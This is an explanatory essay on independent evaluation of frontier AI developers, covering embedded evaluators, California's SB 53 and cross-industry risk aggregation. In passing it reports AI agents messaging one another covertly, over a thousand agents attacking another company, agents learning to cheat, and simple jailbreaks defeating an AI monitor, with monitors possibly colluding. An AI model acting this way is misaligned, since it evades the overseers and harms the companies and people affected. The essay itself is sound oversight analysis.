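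Apollo Research disagrees with Cotra about method more than about secrecy. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators then verify or falsify. This resembles a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a company's claims are vague, the remedy might be to make the company write better ones.

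Apollo is trying this at OpenAI, where a team of six will work for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims it will assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
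4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

These claims are much more precise than "the risk is low", and a single clear case could refute the third. Confirming the third is harder because Apollo can only find attempts that left traces in the records. The third claim therefore depends heavily on the fourth. Writing the claims down makes this dependence visible, which is an advantage over a general investigation.

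When a company supplies specific claims for an evaluator to test, the evaluator may check only what those claims cover. It is hard to imagine that a company would have written, before July, "our agents do not use the software-installation service to send one another messages" and invited somebody to test it. An investigator who was not working from a list of claims might have noticed the messages.

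The two approaches can run side by side. METR's planned assessment at OpenAI is closer to Cotra's model, since METR will choose its own priorities when looking for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. The disagreement is mainly about which approach should come first, and Cotra seems right for now. Apollo can test its four claims only because earlier investigations showed which kinds of misbehaviour to ask about. Since regulators can't enforce a hypothesis, they will need claims like Apollo's once they want to enforce a common standard.

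### What evaluators can say at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Under the terms it gave Apollo, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Unusually, Apollo also can't publish anything it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

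An engineer might mention over lunch that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in September. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If they don't, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm it, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. There is a fair argument for the rule, since employees can be wrong and lunch conversations are poor evidence. However, much of the value of being on site comes from learning how things work in practice rather than how the documents describe them, and the rule restricts this kind of evidence the most.

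Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI made voluntarily, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September. Critics of the conditions included former OpenAI safety researchers.

### Who takes part, and who pays

All this access is voluntary. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The heads of xAI and Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded evaluators, but that does not mean their companies have admitted any. Companies that expect bad results have the most reason not to take part, so those that do are probably safer than average. Any judgement about the whole industry has to allow for this difference.

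Even a company that willingly grants access might reduce or end it after an evaluator publishes a harsh report, and both sides know this. The AI Evaluator Forum therefore asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues when the findings are unflattering.

METR has unusually strict funding rules. Most of its income comes from donations, and it accepts none from AI companies or employees of frontier developers. Two of its funders have a professional interest in the subject. The UK AI Security Institute supports METR, and the European AI Office pays it for technical help with assessing loss-of-control risk. Both are public bodies with an interest in accurate findings, so their funding is less worrying than company money would be.

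METR accepts a significant amount of free model use from the companies it assesses, and discloses this. Anthropic supplied some for the November assessment, and METR used it mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny. The gift creates only a modest conflict of interest, because METR could pay for the use itself if it had to. A greater concern is that an evaluator may use a company's own model to read the evidence about that company. OpenAI's model made errors of judgement when investigators used it on the July transcripts. It would be an easy check to have a different company's model reread a sample, though confidentiality might rule this out.

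Other evaluators are more dependent on the companies they assess. On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, and that no company runs a larger deployment of its coding tool, Claude Code, than Accenture does. Also on 18 September, the Forum's signatories asked that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture doesn't meet.

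Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Until that exists, the money has to come from elsewhere, and few charities can match a billion dollars.

Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI is the company's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may be useful for safety, but it would be a mistake to count it as outside scrutiny.

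People also move often between these organisations. A November report on California's AI law, introduced below, lists contributors who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the companies' reports. These moves don't discredit the report, but they show how small the field is and why an evaluator might hesitate to offend a future employer.

### What the law requires

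California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they set. California therefore gets a regular account of internal use from every large developer the law covers, whereas METR has to negotiate for this information.

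However, the statute leaves much of the content to the companies, which write both the assessments and the summaries. It requires them to summarise the assessments they have made. It also exempts the summaries from public records requests, so the public can't read them.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers four kinds of event:

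- somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

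*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the Hugging Face break-in did not meet this high bar. Nobody was hurt, which rules out, or nearly rules out, three of the categories. Only the fourth could cover a near miss, and METR had found very little reasoning in which the agents planned to hide from people. Over a thousand agents can therefore cooperate to attack another company without triggering a duty to tell the state.

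Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests. Instead, from 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first is not yet due. A count of zero critical incidents for 2026 would not mean the year was quiet, since it would leave out the July attack. If the report counts several incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether one company had all of them.

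The report will also be slow. An incident in January might not appear in it until about a year later. In that time, the length of tasks agents can complete would grow tenfold at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The report should help legislators see whether the law works, but it will be of little use for assessing risk in the coming months.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) defends the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. The law deals with this by trusting companies to design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose evidence, and giving the government some power to check it. So far, the law has led to much more trust in companies than verification, and the paper accepts that California still has to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets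 enough information about serious incidents.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The Illinois law, SB 315, goes further than California's by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply with it.

In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to let qualified independent evaluators test their models, with some exceptions. They also agree to send reports on their models to the EU's AI Office and to report serious incidents within days. These duties are more useful to an assessor than SB 53's because they involve outside testing and apply even when no one has been injured. But most of what companies submit goes to the regulator, not the public, and signing is optional. Meta, which took part in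 METR's exercise, declined to sign in 2025.

### Auditors and accident investigators

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two recently signed California laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. A report that the governor released in November recommends requiring independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. It also proposes wider incident reporting and a power for the state to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency.

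Compulsory testing would remove the worst feature of the present system, which is that a company can decline to be tested, but it wouldn't answer Cotra's objection. Even if the state registers auditors and checks that they own no shares in the company, they still won't have a method for measuring the risk. If testing becomes compulsory before such a method exists, auditors will probably check what is easy to check, such as whether a document exists and whether somebody signed it.

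Another proposal is an accident investigator for AI, modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The Board can compel people to hand over evidence and publishes its findings. Courts can't admit its reports in lawsuits for damages, which makes it a little easier for companies to be frank. In July, an equivalent for AI could have examined the related incidents that OpenAI kept out of METR's investigation. But it would investigate only after something had gone wrong, so it could improve the evidence from incidents but not replace regular access.

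### Scores for written policies

Assessors who lack access can at least grade what companies publish. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the written safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and the median score on mitigations for loss of control was 6%.

That result is dismal, but the score measures what a document promises, so it doesn't mean that companies have 6% of the protection they need. A company would get no credit for excellent monitoring that it left out of its framework, but would score well for describing excellent monitoring it hadn't built. OpenAI already had a framework in July, but it had not applied its reasoning monitors to the agents in those evaluations. Grading the framework's text would not have revealed this.

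The score also leaves out how dangerous the company's models are. A developer with weak models may pose almost no risk this year even if its framework is terrible, while one with the strongest models in the world could pose a serious risk even with the best framework of the 12. Averaging over 65 criteria can also hide a critical gap. A company could do well on 64 of them and still be dangerous if the remaining one is whether anyone can shut its agents down.

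The scores are better evidence of which commitments outsiders can hold a company to. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A promise to "monitor as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to review every alert within an hour, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague unless California sets a minimum level of detail.

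## How are judgements about single developers combined into one for the industry?

METR planned to combine its assessments of individual companies into one for the industry, but the plan included no rule for doing so. METR wanted to know whether the industry "in aggregate" poses a significant near-term risk, which could mean at least four things: the chance that at least one developer loses control, the total expected harm from all developers, the state of the worst developer, or the state of a typical one.

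Which meaning matters depends on who is asking. A government planning for an emergency mostly wants to know the chance of at least one failure, while an insurer cares more about expected harm. An inspector with time for only one visit should go to the worst developer. Someone drafting an industry standard needs to know what developers typically do.

An industry can be getting safer by some of the four measures but not by others. In a hypothetical industry of four developers, each has a 1% chance in spring of losing control within six months, which would cause $100 billion of damage. By autumn, three have cut the chance to 0.2%. The fourth has rushed to deploy much more capable agents, so its chance is now 3% and the damage would be $200 billion.

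| Measure | Spring | Autumn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one loses control (if independent) | 3.9% | 3.6% | Slightly better |
| Expected damage | $4.0 billion | $6.6 billion | Worse |
| Chance at the worst developer | 1% | 3% | Worse |
| Chance at a typical (median) developer | 1% | 0.2% | Better |

METR's spring conclusion applies to all four companies, so it doesn't depend on choosing between these measures. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment at any of the companies, even the best protected, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation, even at the worst protected. This approach leaves out anything that is true of only one or two companies.

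The evidence from the four companies was also uneven. Only Anthropic had let a METR researcher attack its monitors from inside. According to 80,000 Hours, the researcher, David Rein, suspected that the monitors still had 5 to 20 basic vulnerabilities. Nobody had looked as hard at the other companies, so his estimate doesn't show that Anthropic is less secure than they are.

### The chance that at least one fails

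If a developer's chance of losing control is p, its chance of avoiding this is 1 − p. When the developers are independent, multiplying these figures gives the chance that all of them avoid it. The chance that at least one fails is the rest:

P(at least one) = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol Π means multiplying the terms for all the developers together. For four hypothetical developers with a 1% risk each, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%.

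If each of four developers has a 1% probability of losing control of its AI in a given period, the probability that at least one does is 1% if they can fail only together, and 4%, the sum, if no two can fail in the same period. An assessor who doesn't know how the failures are related can therefore still say that the industry-wide probability lies between the largest single probability and the sum of them all.

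Dependence cuts the chance of at least one failure from 3.9% to 1%, but it raises the chance that all four developers fail from one in 100 million to one in 100. Four failures at once would probably do more than four times the damage of one, because governments and investigators would have to deal with them all together and might have no unaffected developer to turn to for help. An industry-wide assessment should therefore report the chance of several failures separately.

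### The company that didn't volunteer

Adding a fifth developer that has refused to take part and has a 10% chance of losing control would raise the total, assuming independence, from 3.9% to about 13.5%. Halving the risk at all four assessed developers would then lower the total only to 11.8%, while halving it at the fifth alone would lower it to 8.7%.

An assessment that covers only companies that volunteer can miss most of the industry's risk, even if it is right about each of them, because the companies that stay out may well be riskier. 80,000 Hours reports that METR intended to repeat its exercise later in 2026 with any companies willing to take part, so the group may also change between rounds. If a risky company dropped out, the reported risk would fall even though the industry was no safer.

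The simplest remedy is to name the companies assessed and limit the conclusion to them, but a government needs an answer for the whole industry. An assessor can also estimate a range for each missing developer from public evidence, such as incidents, published safety policies and tests of released models. If the fifth developer's chance could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the total runs from 4.0% to 13.5%, assuming the developers' risks are independent. That range is wide, but it shows that even a little information about the fifth developer would be more useful than complete information about the other four.

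Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours knew of no rule at xAI or DeepSeek that requires two people to approve access to a model's weights. Such a rule might exist without outsiders knowing, so the lack of public evidence for one should raise the risk estimate only somewhat.

It also helps to state how much of the industry an assessment covers. In its current exercise on private markets, which is also voluntary, the Bank of England reports that the participating specialist fund managers account for about a third of UK private equity buyouts and half of private lending to companies. An AI evaluator could publish the participating developers' share of computing power or agent runs. But their share of activity can differ from their share of risk. In the five-developer example, the assessment covers four of the developers, but they contribute only four of the 14 percentage points in the sum.

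### Common causes

Developers train their models in similar ways. If rewarding agents for apparent success teaches them to cheat, it will probably do so at every company that trains them this way.

Shared suppliers and software are another source of dependence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, lists faults that could affect many of them at once:

- data poisoning, in which somebody tampers with material that every developer uses for training;
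- hidden instructions that spread from one agent to another;
- flaws in widely used standards for connecting agents to tools, such as the Model Context Protocol;
- an outage or a successful attack at a shared provider.

Events that are expensive for insurers sometimes pose little risk to control. For example, an outage that stops a million agents could be very expensive, but the stopped agents couldn't escape human control. An outage would be dangerous for control if it took the monitors offline while the agents kept running.

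Wiblin points out that AI companies all use their own models to monitor their agents, partly because getting permission to use a competitor's is a hassle. An agent and a monitor from the same model family may have the same blind spots, or might even collude. A company can check for this by showing the monitor staged misbehaviour to see whether it raises an alert, but Wiblin says companies aren't yet doing so at scale.

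This links failures within a company more than failures across companies. A trick that works on every model family is a wider danger. Rein found that very basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, worked reliably against Anthropic's AI monitor. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* includes universal jailbreaks among the shared weaknesses, and one of those might defeat the monitors at every company. Using different model families gives some protection. If all the companies switched to the best monitor on the market, each might be safer on its own, but one flaw could then cause monitoring to fail at all of them.

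The effect of common causes on the total depends on whether the individual assessments already include them. Suppose four assessors each estimate a 1% risk by studying only dangers inside their company, and all four miss a 1% chance that a supplier's fault makes every developer lose control. Each company's real risk is then about 2%, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. This is higher than the sum of the four estimates, 4%, because the sum is an upper limit only if each estimate covers every cause of failure.

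Insurers already have mathematical tools for losses that tend to occur together. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) explains that these tools are hard to apply to AI catastrophes because there are no historical data to estimate how strongly the losses are linked. The paper concludes that the only option is to use data from comparable events, such as cloud outages, attacks through shared software, or updates that made a model worse. These events are a fair guide to how a technical fault spreads, but they are little help in judging whether agents at different companies would misbehave for the same reason.

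Assessors can also make the same mistake about every developer. METR's spring judgements about all four companies relied on the premise that the best models must write out long chains of reasoning. In an invented example, such a premise has a 90% chance of being true. Each developer's risk is 0.5% if it is true and 5.5% if it is false, so each developer's overall risk is still 1%. Compared with four independent risks of 1%, the chance of at least one failure barely changes, at 3.8%, but the chance that all four fail is about 90 times as high. Using one evaluator for the whole industry makes the results easier to compare but also makes shared errors like this more likely. It would be sensible for a second team, using different methods, to check at least one company.

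An evaluator who works at several companies is well placed to notice a fault they share, but may not be free to warn them all. Evaluators could agree with each company in advance that they may describe a serious shared fault to the others without revealing where they found it.

### Risks that arise between companies

Assessing each company separately misses some risks, most clearly those from competitive pressure. METR's spring conclusion assumes a "high-priority effort" to shut a rogue deployment down, but a company may hesitate to make that effort if it means stopping work for a month while a rival carries on. Kokotajlo told the Senate subcommittee that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing each other towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything. If one company in a race cuts corners, the risk rises at the others too, because they have to keep up.

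Competitive pressure doesn't always prevent companies from slowing down. Cotra recounts that both companies reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents. An assessor could ask each company what it would do if it had to pause alone, and what it would do if its main rival paused too. A large difference between the two answers would show that the company's safety depends on its rival's decisions.

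Agents from different companies can also interact. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* counts unexpected behaviour from interactions between businesses' agents as a further source of linked losses. The German wiki that OpenAI's agents used shows how this might start, because any agent with web access could have read the workarounds there. Other agents might then have copied them, as agents in experiments copied cheating by their teammates. If two companies each test their agents in isolation, neither will find out what happens when those agents share a website.

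Assessments of single developers can also miss the risk from stolen weights. A thief who copies a model gets its abilities but not the company's monitors, access rules or security staff. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's risk in July was low mainly because its models couldn't do much harm. That reason would still hold after a theft, at least until someone improved the model. If a company's risk is low because of good safeguards, that reason no longer applies once the model is stolen. The company's assessor may count the theft only as a security failure, while nobody assesses the thief.

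These interactions are a more basic problem for the formula than common causes are. The formula treats each developer's probability as a fixed number that an assessor can measure separately. If a theft or a rival's decision can change that number, the assessor has to study how the companies affect one another before using the formula.

### What bank supervisors learned

Bank supervisors faced a similar problem. In a stress test, they estimate how much capital a bank would lose in a hypothetical crisis. Before the financial crisis of 2008, they mostly assessed banks one by one. The failure to model the links within and between banks led to a "dramatic underestimation" of the risks, according to *Making supervisory stress tests more macroprudential* (2015), a working paper from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards.

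The paper also cites the economist Andrew Crockett, who observed that a supervisor worried about individual banks compares them to find the one that differs from the rest, while a supervisor worried about the whole system may be more concerned if they all follow the same strategy. Four AI companies with nearly identical monitoring would pass the first supervisor's comparison but would concern the second.

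A test that covers many firms may still assess each firm separately rather than the system as a whole. The Financial Stability Institute points out that even a test of much of the banking sector may be designed to find out whether individual banks are resilient. METR's spring exercise was closer to a test of individual firms, since it covered four companies but concentrated on what agents could do inside each one.

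To combine assessments of single firms into one for the financial system, supervisors have simulated how losses spread. *Integrating contagion risk into the 2025 EU-wide stress test* (Grassi, Kosiahn and colleagues, 2025) combines data on 96 banks, thousands of investment funds and the insurance sector. Its model starts with the direct losses from a fall in markets. Firms that run short of cash then have to sell assets, which pushes prices down and causes losses for others with similar holdings. Some of those firms have to sell too, and the calculation repeats until new losses are close to zero. The direct losses reduced banks' main capital ratio by 2.39 percentage points, and the knock-on effects reduced it by another 0.29 points, or about 12% more. In a different supervisory model, described in the Basel paper, considering banks' losses but not their access to cash would have understated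 the overall impact by about 30%.

In the first exercise of its kind, the Bank of England (2024) asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms, over several rounds, what they would do during a severe two-week market shock. Many of the non-banks expected to borrow extra cash from banks against their government bonds, but the banks generally weren't willing to lend it. Each firm's plan may have looked reasonable separately, and the problem appeared only when the Bank compared the plans.

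An AI evaluator could copy this with fairly little effort. The evaluator could ask each developer what it would do if it discovered that its main internal model had been deceiving staff for months, then show each developer the others' answers and ask again. If all four planned to call in the same few outside investigators, the plan would fail if they all needed help at once, even if it would work for one company alone. Only three outsiders worked on site at OpenAI to investigate the July break-in, which suggests that this worry is realistic.

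Supervisors still find contagion hard to model. The Basel group said more research was needed on how banks' balance sheets change under stress and how trouble in finance and trouble in the wider economy worsen each other. The ECB cautions that the results of such extended tests depend on which channels the modellers choose, and that the tests cover only some of the risks. Bank supervisors at least have data on who owes money to whom, but nobody keeps comparable records of how AI companies' systems depend on one another. The 12% and 30% figures therefore can't be applied to AI. The useful lesson is that leaving out the connections made these results too optimistic.

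### Adding up words

Bank supervisors can add up losses in euros, but AI evaluators mostly have verbal judgements to combine, and they have fair reasons for using words instead of numbers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the field has no stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so quickly. Cotra thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over months, since AI systems that improve their successors might suddenly produce far more powerful ones. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR said that both its own researchers and the company's were significantly uncertain about what the evidence meant, and a precise percentage would have concealed that uncertainty.

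Verbal ratings such as "low" are hard to combine because they don't specify a probability. Suppose four developers are each rated "low" risk and their failures are independent. If "low" means 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.4%. If it means 5%, the chance is nearly 19%, which few people would call low. An assessor who rates the industry "low" because all four developers are "low" is assuming that each probability is small enough for the combined risk to be low too.

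"Plausibly" is even harder to combine across companies. Suppose it means a 30% chance, and an event is plausible at each of four companies independently. There is then a 76% chance that it happens at one or more of them and a 0.8% chance that it happens at all four. The same four judgements would therefore support saying both that the event will probably happen at some company and that it almost certainly won't happen at all of them.

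Words such as "low" and "plausible" may stand for very different probabilities within one document. In its review of Anthropic's August report, METR wrote that catastrophic risks were "low" and that it was "plausible" that the models had crossed a warning threshold. A reader might reasonably take the first to mean 1% and the second 40%, or the first 5% and the second 15%. The problem gets worse when the ratings come from different companies, each with its own definitions. The period also matters, because a steady 1% risk per month adds up to about 11% over a year.

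Assigning numerical ranges to words such as "low" would solve much of this. If every assessor used "low" for a risk below 1% over the next six months, the combined risk from four "low" developers would be below 4%, however strongly their failures depended on one another. Assessors wouldn't need to know whether a particular risk was 0.2% or 0.7%, but they would still have the difficult task of including common causes and interactions in each figure.

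### Should evaluators publish probabilities?

People can compare a probability with the level of risk they are prepared to accept, which they can't do with a word like "plausible". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. Even assuming that companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five of them. The study notes that many systems of risk management would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and would probably require safeguards.

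The estimates in the same study are rough. According to the study, biases may have inflated some of them, and they are broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten, a standard that would treat 10% and 1% as consistent. The chance of at least one catastrophe also depends on how the 24 risks are related. It would be above 77% if they were independent, but could be little more than 10% if they all came from the same few underlying events.

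A deeper objection is that nobody can give a probability to something they haven't thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many catastrophic risks from frontier AI have been neither observed nor anticipated, so the main weakness of current analysis is an incomplete list of events. It proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, including their causes and what might prevent them. Insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the results. The groups stay independent, presumably so that the people who write a vivid account don't also decide how likely it is.

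This would suit an industry-wide assessment quite well, because the writers could invent events that involve several companies and that no company's own assessor would consider. But the approach can only reduce the number of unanticipated events, not eliminate them.

People may also quote the number and forget how weak the evidence was. A minister could easily cite a published "2%" in a speech as a scientific measurement. One outcome can't show whether the number was right, because an event with a 2% or 10% risk usually doesn't happen.

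Publishing ranges seems better than publishing nothing, because whatever a government does will assume some level of risk anyway. Evaluators could make their ranges more credible by also forecasting smaller events. For example, they could estimate the chance that at least one of the assessed companies will disclose, within six months, a group of agents that ran without permission for more than a week. Such events are common enough that readers could judge an evaluator's probabilities after a few years.

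### Pooling results without names

METR's public report on its spring exercise didn't rank the companies. Similarly, the Bank of England will publish combined findings from its private markets exercise for the whole system, and for particular sectors where possible, but nothing about individual firms.

Pooling of this kind protects trade secrets and avoids embarrassing companies that volunteered. It can also hide the most important fact, which is how the risk is spread across developers. An average risk of 1% across four developers could mean that each is at 1%, or that three are at 0.1% and the fourth is at 3.7%. In the second case, almost all the risk comes from one company, and its customers can't tell which one it is.

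The Bank of England publishes results for individual banks in its capital stress test (*Financial Stability Report December 2025*, 2025). It supervises those banks, so it doesn't depend on their goodwill. METR does depend on developers' goodwill, and if it insisted on publishing names, the riskiest companies might stay away. Anonymity is very valuable if it brings those companies in. In the earlier example, the total would be 13.5% in an anonymous assessment that included the fifth developer, but 3.9% in a named assessment without it.

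An assessment that finds a bad result at one company is worth much less if the report only gives an average across companies. An evaluator could publish the whole range without names, for example by reporting that the slowest of five companies took nine days to act on a serious alert and the fastest took an hour. A government would then know that one company had a serious problem, and the evaluator might tell it the name in confidence. With so few companies, the anonymity might not last. The other four would have a strong reason to announce that they weren't the slowest, and once all four had done so, readers could identify the slowest by elimination.
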